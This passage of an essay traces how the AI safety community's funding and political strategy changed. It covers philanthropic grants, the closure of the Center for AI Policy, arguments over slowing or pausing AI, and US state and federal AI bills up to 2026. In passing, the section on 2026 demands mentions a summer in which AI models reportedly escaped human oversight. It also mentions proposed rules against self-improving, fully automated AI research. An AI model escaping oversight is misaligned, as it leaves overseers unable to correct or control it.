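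But the report does not show a general objection to regulation. GiveWell thought rules might prove necessary, listed policy research among the options for donors, and wanted to look into policy research or advocacy against the misuse of AI. It had also spent only limited time on the subject. Its main advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, both worked on machine learning, so its contacts may be as good an explanation for the emphasis on technical work as any political belief.

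### Money for policy research

Open Philanthropy's later grants are hard to reconcile with simple hostility to the state. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants it had made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He rated 22 of them as more than 90% about governance, and 14 of those were made in 2020. The recipients included established Washington institutions such as the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security, whose staff often move in and out of government. One early grant supported work by Robin Hanson, the economist from the extropian list.

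When Open Philanthropy became the main donor, policy research grew from a few people at Oxford into a large part of the field, which is some evidence that funders influenced the strategy. Advocacy did not grow with it. Either the new donor and the old ones were all reluctant to pay for campaigns, or hardly anyone asked them to.

The RAND Corporation, a large research institute with close ties to the US military, also received several grants. One was $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he wished, and he put it into RAND's centre on technology and security policy. Open Philanthropy would have been unlikely to give a former intelligence official such freedom if it had thought government officials hopeless. But the grant also shows how much Open Philanthropy relied on people it already knew, since Matheny had founded CSET and worked at FHI.

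The 24 grants from about early 2025 have the same emphasis. The largest were $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford University, $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $3.6 million for more of the MIT research. Open Philanthropy gave less than a fifth of the total to technical research. These grants are only part of a year's giving and may not be typical, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy thought governments mattered.

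Open Philanthropy readily funded advocacy outside AI. Grants it announced around the same time included about $1.3 million for campaigns to improve the treatment of farm animals in Spain, $334,000 for fish welfare advocacy in Norway and $1.1 million to help skilled workers use existing American visas. A libertarian might well support easier immigration, but would be less keen on campaigns for rules about fish farms. Open Philanthropy clearly thought campaigns could work and knew how to fund them.

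Something about AI therefore probably held Open Philanthropy back. Animal campaigners have specific demands, such as larger cages or no cages, but Open Philanthropy had no such list for AI. Muehlhauser noted that his "sign uncertainty" came up more often in governance than in technical alignment research, so this caution favoured technical work. He also wrote that annual spending on governance fluctuated with the staff time available.

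### The 2024 count and the growth since

In 2024 a critic of Open Philanthropy found that it had made surprisingly few technical AI safety grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* put that year's total at $28 million, 68% of which went to evaluations, meaning tests of what AI models can do. Excluding evaluations, funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The critic worried that people would learn a lot about when dangerous systems appeared but be unable to prevent them.

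The count was rough because it covered only part of the year, relied mostly on grant titles, and contained acknowledged errors. The 2022 figure also seems too high for technical research and ordinary field-building alone, and probably includes the $13.3 million for MIT. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on testing language models. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff. In November 2022, it had only one person working mainly on technical research grants. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in technical work.

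The funder's own figures give a very different impression. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026 under its new name, Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for 2024. This includes field-building and security as well as technical research, and counts money when Coefficient Giving promised it. The equivalent total for 2025 was $351 million, and Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

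Much of the new money is for technical research. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won $10 million for a planned institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after he first spoke to the funder.

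Coefficient Giving's totals do not seem to include its policy grants, so the share for policy in 2026 is unknown. It has recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington and was advertising for more staff there in the summer. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors compiled in mid-2026, gives a 2025 total of about $400 million rather than $351 million. Policy work may account for some of the difference, but the two figures cover different sets of grants.

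The bulletin's estimates for the five largest funders are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

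Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $144 million to the field since 2019. He wants it to support helpful uses of AI and restrictions on AI, including certificates for data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches, as well as the liability laws and speed limits. No other large funder in *AI safety funder bulletin* has such an openly restrictive programme. But his fund provided about 6% of the money listed for 2025 and will provide less than 2% in 2026, because the other funders are growing so fast.

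The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will provide about 14% of the 2026 total. It plans to spend the money on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. These are useful subjects, but a group that wants to stop OpenAI's research probably can't expect a grant. If such funding keeps growing, the field may become less willing to oppose AI companies, for reasons unrelated to anyone's views of government in 2000.

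Governments have also become important donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute and related programmes, $74 million from another British agency and $36.5 million from Canada, nearly all since 2023. It concluded that government money had overtaken philanthropy. That may have been true for a year or two, but Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more in 2026 than the $764 million in itemised grants that the dataset records from all sources since 2005.

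### The Center for AI Policy

The clearest complaint about the lack of money for advocacy came from the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group founded in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It drafted a bill that would have required licences for the most advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. In two years its staff met with congressional offices more than 400 times. Three offices accepted changes it proposed to their bills, including one that gave a safety office more power.

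In 2025 the center's director, Green-Lowe, wrote that it had been "unable to get funding from traditional donors" and would have to close within 30 days unless others helped. The center closed that year.

In a fairly candid explanation, a former employee later said that the center had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff had also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team had left early. People familiar with the funders persuaded him that these mistakes had mattered more than the staff first thought. He also admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved.

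But he thought funders were also to blame. They feared that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or use up politicians' limited attention, so they demanded more of advocates than of researchers. He estimated that the main funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. There were more than ten training fellowships for new researchers but none for people who wanted to go straight into advocacy. His best guess was that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of the field's money, or $20 million a year, though he thought the share could be anywhere between 1% and 15%.

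This estimate covers only groups that can lobby freely. Advocacy makes up about 10% of the early 2025 grants because that total also includes $2.3 million for Global Shield and $580,000 for Good Ancestors, an Australian group, both to campaign on catastrophic risks in general. American tax law also accounts for some of the shortage, because it limits lobbying by ordinary charities. Groups organised under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction and many foundations cannot support them. These rules make research easier to fund than lobbying, whatever the donor's political views.

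Funders did support some advocacy. Tallinn's fund supported the Center for AI Policy more than once. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Open Philanthropy gave large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including its lobbying arm. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and promotes AI issues. But it gave the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, enough for about one more year.

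Open Philanthropy does not seem to have replied publicly about the Center for AI Policy, but two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, explained their general approach in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025. They wrote that governments "have a crucial role to play" and should already be using many of their powers to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They gave California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, as an example of valuable work. They also wanted AI safety to keep support in both American parties, and were usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks.

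These principles do not explain why the Center for AI Policy failed to get a grant. It had deliberately worked with both parties, and its licensing bill focused on the worst risks. A funder could still have thought the bill too ambitious, or the organisation too badly run. The former employee's own list of mistakes makes the second explanation quite believable. But donors often help a promising research group through early management trouble, and it is not clear they would do the same for lobbyists.

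One reader of the former employee's account suggested a less flattering explanation, pointing to Moskovitz's financial interest in AI companies and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The reader did not accuse them of greed, but thought people naturally hope that businesses they are close to will succeed. The former employee doubted that profit played a role, though he thought some important funders trusted the companies too much. This could have made Open Philanthropy slower to fund efforts to pressure AI companies, but nobody has produced evidence of a grant it refused for that reason.

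The Future of Life Institute is a large exception to the shortage of money for advocacy. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. The totals above exclude this donation, which was many times what the whole field spent on research that year. Not all of it should count as advocacy money, since the institute also funds technical research, and it did not spend the money at once. Still, the donation shows that a group willing to lobby could attract an enormous gift. The institute was already campaigning by then, but the money made it much less dependent on what other donors wanted.

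### What the records leave out

Grant records leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their safety researchers. Replacing the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company with charities of the same size would have cost roughly $32 million a year in 2023, though this estimate is very uncertain. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million for AI safety that year. Including the salaries would therefore make technical research look considerably more important.

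Investments are missing too. Anthropic's first two investment rounds alone raised $704 million, almost as much as all the itemised grants in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which cover more than 20 years. The two sums are not equivalent, because investors hope to get their money back. But charitable gifts alone give a very incomplete account of where the community's wealth went.

Announcements can also mislead. Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund promised about $160 million when it opened in 2022, but the dataset lists only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from it before his company collapsed that November. Some funders choose not to publish their political grants, and charity databases do not cover donations to candidates, which had become important by the 2026 elections. Both omissions make advocacy look smaller than it was, especially in recent years.

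The most important missing evidence is a record of rejected applications. If funders turned down dozens of good proposals for lobbying between 2015 and 2022, their preferences did much to keep the community out of politics. If few people sent them any, the community stayed out because of what potential applicants wanted or knew how to do. The Future of Life Institute had to reject most of the 300 applications it received in 2015, but it had asked for research proposals, so even a complete list of the rejected ones would not settle the question.

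## Why did many change their minds about slowing AI after 2022?

In 2022 most of the AI safety community still thought that trying to slow AI would be hopeless or harmful. Three years later MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and many others wanted at least some binding rules. This change helps test how much the community's early political views mattered. If distrust of the state had kept people out of politics, they should have lost that distrust before changing their strategy. The people who explained their change in most detail still distrusted the state, but they had less hope in technical research than before and more hope that somebody would listen.

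### The argument before ChatGPT

In August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT was released, Scott Alexander wrote that the most common question he got about AI safety was why the movement did not do more to hold AI back. He defended cooperation with AI companies, but also considered whether governments could slow AI. He knew they could cripple an industry, as with Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. He imagined a coalition of trade unions, anti-technology conservatives, civil libertarians and critics of biased algorithms. He also thought that rules about who owns training data might slow research without anyone having to attack the companies.

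Alexander's main worry was who would take the lead instead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates and admitted that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might be different. The answer depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose OpenAI's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Facebook's would have a 30% chance if built in the same year. Facebook's system in 2044 would still be safer than OpenAI's in 2040 if four more years of research cut the danger by over a third. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard". But when he said this to AI policy researchers, they asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of alignment, and he conceded the point.

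*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, centres on a similar comparison. It appeared on 22 December, three weeks after ChatGPT, but Grace had been discussing the subject for months. She caricatured the community's history as a conversation. Some people set out to design a perfectly good superintelligence, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. Others then suggest stopping the dangerous AI from being built. The first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and says that it may be arrogant but isn't "delusional".

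Grace objected to "such different standards of ambition" for technical safety and politics. If people had been as defeatist about technical safety, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. This seems a fair criticism of MIRI, which had spent years on mathematics that it admitted might not work. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain why the community tried technical safety and hardly considered politics. That doesn't prove politics was the better choice, because a few mathematicians may reasonably work on a very hard problem that suits them.

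Her answers to the main objections she had heard were:

| Objection | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| People cannot stop a valuable technology | They have held back many |
| China or a reckless company would win the race | A race is not worth winning if the prize is death |
| The whole world would have to agree | Shared information, social norms and similar national laws can also coordinate people |
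| Ordinary people will never believe in the danger | Many strangers already find it plausible |
| It would betray friendly AI researchers | Many of them are worried too, and they have no right to endanger everyone |
| A delay of a few years is useless | Research, politics and public opinion can change a lot in that time |
| Regulators do not understand AI | Ignorant rules can slow things down perfectly well |
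| Fast progress now may be safer | Possibly, but she knew of no decisive analysis |

Only the objection about regulators concerns the quality of government, and it is about their ignorance rather than their right to interfere. Grace also suspected that people had less respectable motives: they hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, disliked conflict, found the work fascinating, or hated to sound like Luddites. Many libertarians share the love of technology behind these motives, but it is not the same as distrust of the state. She stressed that she knew only her own corner of the community, and people may not mention their politics when they give reasons. One reader replied that many members had little experience of politics and "highly negative views about government capabilities".

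In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Congress to write unworkable rules, which was a good objection to regulation if the aim was to get a Friendly AI built. But if the aim is delay, unworkable rules may be useful. Someone with a very low opinion of government can therefore oppose regulation while they want AI built and favour it once they want AI stopped. However, as another reader pointed out in a later discussion, clumsy rules may also slow safety research.

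### Technologies that people held back

Grace gave about ten examples of valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists paused some early work on recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines at Asilomar. Nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food have advanced more slowly than they could have. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic alteration of children, though no treaty binds them all and the technology might give a country an advantage. When a scientist in China edited embryos that became babies, the government imprisoned him.

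She also doubted that economic forces push every useful invention forward. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

These examples show that people can slow a valuable technology, but they are less convincing about AI. Governments restrained nuclear power much more effectively than nuclear weapons, and a similar result for AI would hold back useful products while armies built the most dangerous ones. A LessWrong reader later argued that AI combines three difficulties that none of these examples had together: the danger is hard to demonstrate, stopping would be very expensive, and countries would have to act together quickly. The genetic cases come closest, because countries with very different governments reached similar rules,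 but no company was earning billions from designer babies.

### When is a race worth running?

People who opposed slowing down often assumed that AI developers were in an arms race, where each side does better by building whatever its rival does. Grace changed one feature of the usual model. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. If only one builds and all goes well, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose all they have. Your average gain or loss is then:

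| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change, so an agreement could last.

The result depends on p, the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p, which is better than holding back only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better unless p is above 90%. A player who puts the risk at 10% should race, one who puts it at 60% should look for an agreement, and one who puts it at 95% should stop even if nobody else does. As in Yudkowsky's 2001 example, pessimism about AI is enough to change the answer.

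The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, which favours racing. In a more complicated model, players divide their effort between safety and speed. Grace found a case in which a player's best plan was to work entirely on safety and lose the race, even though unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of killing everyone and the rival cared nothing for safety. This was because half of the benefit of the player's safety work went to the rival, who would otherwise have won with no safety at all. Other assumptions give different results, so the model is better evidence that racing is not obviously right than that racing is wrong.

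### The strongest replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two general objections to slowing AI. The first, much like Alexander's argument against shaming companies, was that it would probably penalise careful developers most. If the public demanded limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, the rules might bind those with safety teams and miss competitors who call the same thing a "powerful tool". This argument is good against voluntary pauses but weaker against a law that applies to everyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

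His second objection was that a pause could create an "overhang". Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward when it ended. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away, governments impose a three-year pause, and developers then need only four more years instead of six. Dangerous AI would arrive after seven years, so the three-year pause would delay it by only one. The last stages would also go by faster, leaving less time to study nearly dangerous models, which matters if researchers learn most from them.

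*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that the leap is a secondary effect of a pause, and that people should not assume it outweighs the main effect, which is delay. Nobody knows how fast the rebound would be. Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips as well as training, though researchers would probably still find better methods.

Another reader argued that the community should prepare to slow AI later, because a year of research with advanced models might be worth perhaps ten times as much as a year in 2022, and clear demonstrations of danger would make politicians more willing to act. This was probably the best argument against an immediate pause, but it also supported starting political work at once, since laws take years to prepare, as Hibbard had said in 2003.

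The strongest doubt about governments came from their handling of virus research. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked earlier in 2022 why anyone would expect governments to ban dangerous AI when they had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. They had even kept funding some of it after the Covid pandemic. Someone replied that the United States had already taken the costly step of denying advanced chips to China, so it evidently treated AI differently. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China might refuse to slow its own AI development.

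Some people kept opposing a pause after the political climate changed. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a worldwide pause and argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that one was very unlikely, and that campaigners could not assume a temporary pause would lead to it. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes his case, the writer Anton Leicht thinks AI development is going fairly well because there is little overhang, several developers compete, and democracies control the supply of chips. He expects any pause that politicians actually passed to be one-sided and badly designed. His objection resembles the community's old fear that a bad law would be worse than none, but it rests largely on the current state of AI development.

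### From the pause letter to a proposed ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. This was a considerable change from the institute's 2015 letter, which had asked only for better research. But the six-month figure was a compromise. When effective altruists debated pausing AI later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

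Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war.

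In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not name a policy, so people who disagreed about pausing could all sign it. Still, it made dismissing the danger as an eccentric worry much harder for politicians.

Losing hope in technical research was not enough on its own to change MIRI's strategy. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its latest research programme had "largely failed", but it did not turn to politics. It spent the next two years looking for other plans and writing up its views. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought persuasion would achieve little. Grace quotes him as saying that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

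In 2023, GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. That autumn, most of its researchers took part in a poll in which the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. Outsiders were also more receptive than expected. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking everyone for their estimate of the chance of doom. One person at MIRI commented on the update that without the belief that alignment research would come too late, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention".

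This is strong evidence that a combination of pessimism and opportunity changed people's minds. It is also some evidence against the simplest version of the "no opening" explanation, because before 2023 MIRI had mostly addressed people who might do technical work, and it discovered the opening partly by trying.

MIRI (2024) then said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international ban. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI should be illegal. Bourgon was still arguing for an international agreement in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous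 AI?* (2026).

Other groups did not go as far. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* criticizes both communities for not making a pause a top priority, and says its author had heard "surprisingly little" about the idea. Many people had come to accept that slowing AI was worth discussing, but far fewer made it their main work.

### What changed in Yudkowsky's argument

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had rejected both regulation and relinquishment. His main premises in 2001 and 2023 were:

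| | 2001 | 2023 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers make AI safe in time? | They are the best hope | It could easily take another 30 years or more | Yes |
| Do the builders understand their AI? | The leading projects will have the brightest people | No, because it consists of "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers | Yes |
| Would delay help? | No, AI gets easier to build while safety stays hard | Yes, if it is long enough and governments keep lowering the limit on computing power | Yes |
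| Who could build dangerous AI? | Eventually a lone hacker | For now, owners of large computing clusters | Partly |
| Can officials recognise a safe design? | No | No, so they should ban all large training runs | No |
| Can a ban work if some countries refuse? | No | Only if the others enforce it by force | Partly |
| Will governments do what is needed? | No | Probably not | Hardly |

Most of the premises that changed are about AI. The first is the most important, because a person who expects researchers to succeed has little reason to stop them. He also no longer argued for hurrying because nanotechnology might kill everyone if AI did not arrive first. His new proposal avoided his best objection to regulation, since inspectors can count chips even if they cannot recognise a Friendly AI.

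Yudkowsky still lacked confidence in governments. In notes added to the TIME article, he said he did not expect them to adopt his plan and wrote, "I expect that we all die." He said he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives because he did not think this "ultimate last resort" was really available to the world, not because he disliked it. But he saw a "tiny flash of hope" in reports that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they often said that perhaps nobody should build such an AI.

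His account of his own motives is probably too simple. In 2001 and 2003 he expressed dislike of politicians and regulation as well as doubt that they could succeed, and people tend to remember their past opinions as more consistent than they were. But his later conduct partly supports his account. If dislike of government had been decisive, he probably would not have proposed one of the most intrusive treaties anyone has suggested while still expecting governments to fail.

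### Libertarians who backed AI laws

Yudkowsky defended his proposal in terms that many libertarians would recognise. In the same notes in TIME, he wrote that the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein and George Orwell had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and those who try to escape may be shot. He thought anyone who wanted a law should say so openly and argue that it was worth enforcing that way. He was angry with self-described libertarians who had called his treaty "violence", and distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He still disliked some ordinary regulation, such as local laws against building homes. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he summed up his position as "There ought to be a law!"

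Alexander, too, was willing to accept strict rules, though reluctantly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, founded an organisation to campaign for the repeal of restrictive American laws, beginning with a 1920 act that protects domestic shipping, but he supports laws on the most advanced AI. None of them had to give up their general preference for markets. Libertarians usually accept that the state may use force to stop one person from harming another, and someone who thinks an AI company might kill everybody can support regulating it on those grounds.

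A reader who reviewed Grace's essay about a year later wrote that many people, including the reviewer, had adopted slowing AI as a goal around the time the essay appeared. But the reviewer also thought technological progress had done so much for humanity that it should create "a huge prior" against stopping almost any technology. The reviewer saw AI as an exception that needed very strong evidence.

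Others made a much smaller exception or none. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, who says he thinks like a classical liberal, writes, "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation," though in 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo had jointly proposed ways to make the leading AI companies more open about their work. Robin Hanson continued to think the fear of AI exaggerated and opposed restrictions. Peter Thiel, once one of MIRI's largest donors, warned in lectures in 2025 that fear of AI and other dangers could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government, and named Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant.

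Yudkowsky, Hanson and Thiel had all moved in libertarian circles 20 years earlier, but their shared political background did not determine what they thought about AI laws in 2025. The best predictor of their views seems to be how likely they thought AI was to kill everyone. These are only a few well-known people, though. Politics may also have influenced their estimates of the danger, since someone who hates the idea of a world government has a reason to look for flaws in an argument that leads to one.

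### Safety without central control

By 2023 some critics were accusing the community of trusting the state too much. Toner (2025) partly agreed in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. She used a distinction from a 1998 book by the writer Virginia Postrel between "dynamism", a world of experiment and competition, and "stasis", which values stability and control. Toner thought some of the AI safety community's policies favored stasis. But she thought it wrong to call its members anti-technology or afraid of all risk, since many of them love new technology and are happy to make long-odds bets.

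Toner's main example was the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. If one ball is black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default, humanity might need constant surveillance of everyone to survive. Toner also criticised efforts to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands, the belief that there should be as few leading AI projects as possible, and a short-lived push in 2023 to require licences for training the most advanced models. She had helped run two workshops on licensing that August, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time.

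These examples count against the view that libertarianism explains the community's whole strategy. People with a strong faith in markets would probably welcome many competing AI projects, but Toner says that the community's preference for a few went unquestioned for a long time. That preference came from the theory that developers in a race take less care when they have more competitors.

She did not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. An AI that killed or ruled people would end a dynamic society, and so could a small group that used AI to keep power permanently. She therefore suggested measures meant to reduce the danger without putting one authority in charge: transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors, and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also valued openly released models, but favored some precautions before developers released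 the most advanced ones.

Toner admitted that she did not really have solutions, and the usefulness of the measures she listed depends on how dangerous AI is. Auditors and whistleblowers can help people correct a mistake, but they are little use if the first serious mistake kills everyone. She answered that humanity is probably finished anyway if a pure black ball exists, and that many technologies are grey, meaning that how dangerous they are depends on how society handles them. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods is very close to black, so he would regard most of her measures as far too weak.

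## Do the early preferences still show in political work since 2023?

Some of the early preferences still show. The preference for light rules had largely disappeared by September 2026, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards. But researchers still outnumber advocates in the AI safety community's policy work, and the community's best-known election network relied heavily on an AI company and its staff.

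### Four early measures

Between 2023 and 2025, the White House, California and New York produced four measures aimed at the most advanced AI:

| Measure | Disclosure | Liability | Approval | Limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Reports to the government on large training runs and safety tests | None | None | None | President Trump revoked it |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Published safety plans and outside audits | The state could sue over severe harm | None | No release if the risk of severe harm was unreasonable | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
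| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Fines for breaking these rules | None | None | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | Fines for breaking these rules | None | None in the final version | Law |

Biden's order mainly required companies to tell the government what they were doing. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, later pointed out that a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. One of his readers replied that having to report bad results gives a company good reason to avoid them. The director also thought it careless to rely on an order that only one party supported. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which supports the director's view. But Congress was very unlikely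 to pass an AI safety law in 2023, so supporters of the order probably gave up little by accepting it.

California's SB 1047 was much more ambitious. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, worked with three advocacy groups, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth organisation. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, and might miss smaller ones used for dangerous purposes.

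After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Encode sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and several industry associations opposed the bill.

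New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Encode supported it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was among its fiercest opponents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

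In both states, the community's groups had supported something stronger than the law that survived, and a governor had cut it back. The two laws alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the community still wanted light rules. They mostly turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. This is useful because a company can no longer quietly ignore its own plan, but a company with a poor plan can still comply. The modest approach also suited the community's main funder, whose leaders had praised SB 53 as an example of valuable work.

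### Stronger demands in 2026

By 2026 the advocacy groups no longer thought disclosure was enough. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate after a summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. They asked for three things as a minimum:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
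- Independent auditing of advanced models should be compulsory.
- States should keep the power to pass stronger laws.

The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and FAR.AI, which is mainly a technical research organisation. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. A coalition like this is new for people who had long preferred to talk to experts and AI companies.

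Members of Congress soon proposed laws of roughly this kind. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
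|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | Companies need approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Part of a licensing system | Binding government standards |

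The revised FRONTIER Act fails on the most important point in the letter to the Senate. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the groups wanted. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and would let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The regulator could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

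With this power, the regulator could limit research that might produce a self-improving AI before anyone had built one. That addresses the hard takeoff scenario that once made Yudkowsky dismiss regulation. Officials could check how much of a company's research humans were still doing.

None of this is law yet. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Still, the political climate has changed a great deal since the veto of SB 1047. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. People who expected any Republican government to reject AI safety because Biden had supported it were too pessimistic.

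### Anthropic as an ally

The preference for good relations with companies has lasted longer. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave money to a group campaigning for tighter rules, but its interests sometimes differ from those of its allies. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. He also reported that AI safety advocates had widely criticised the draft.

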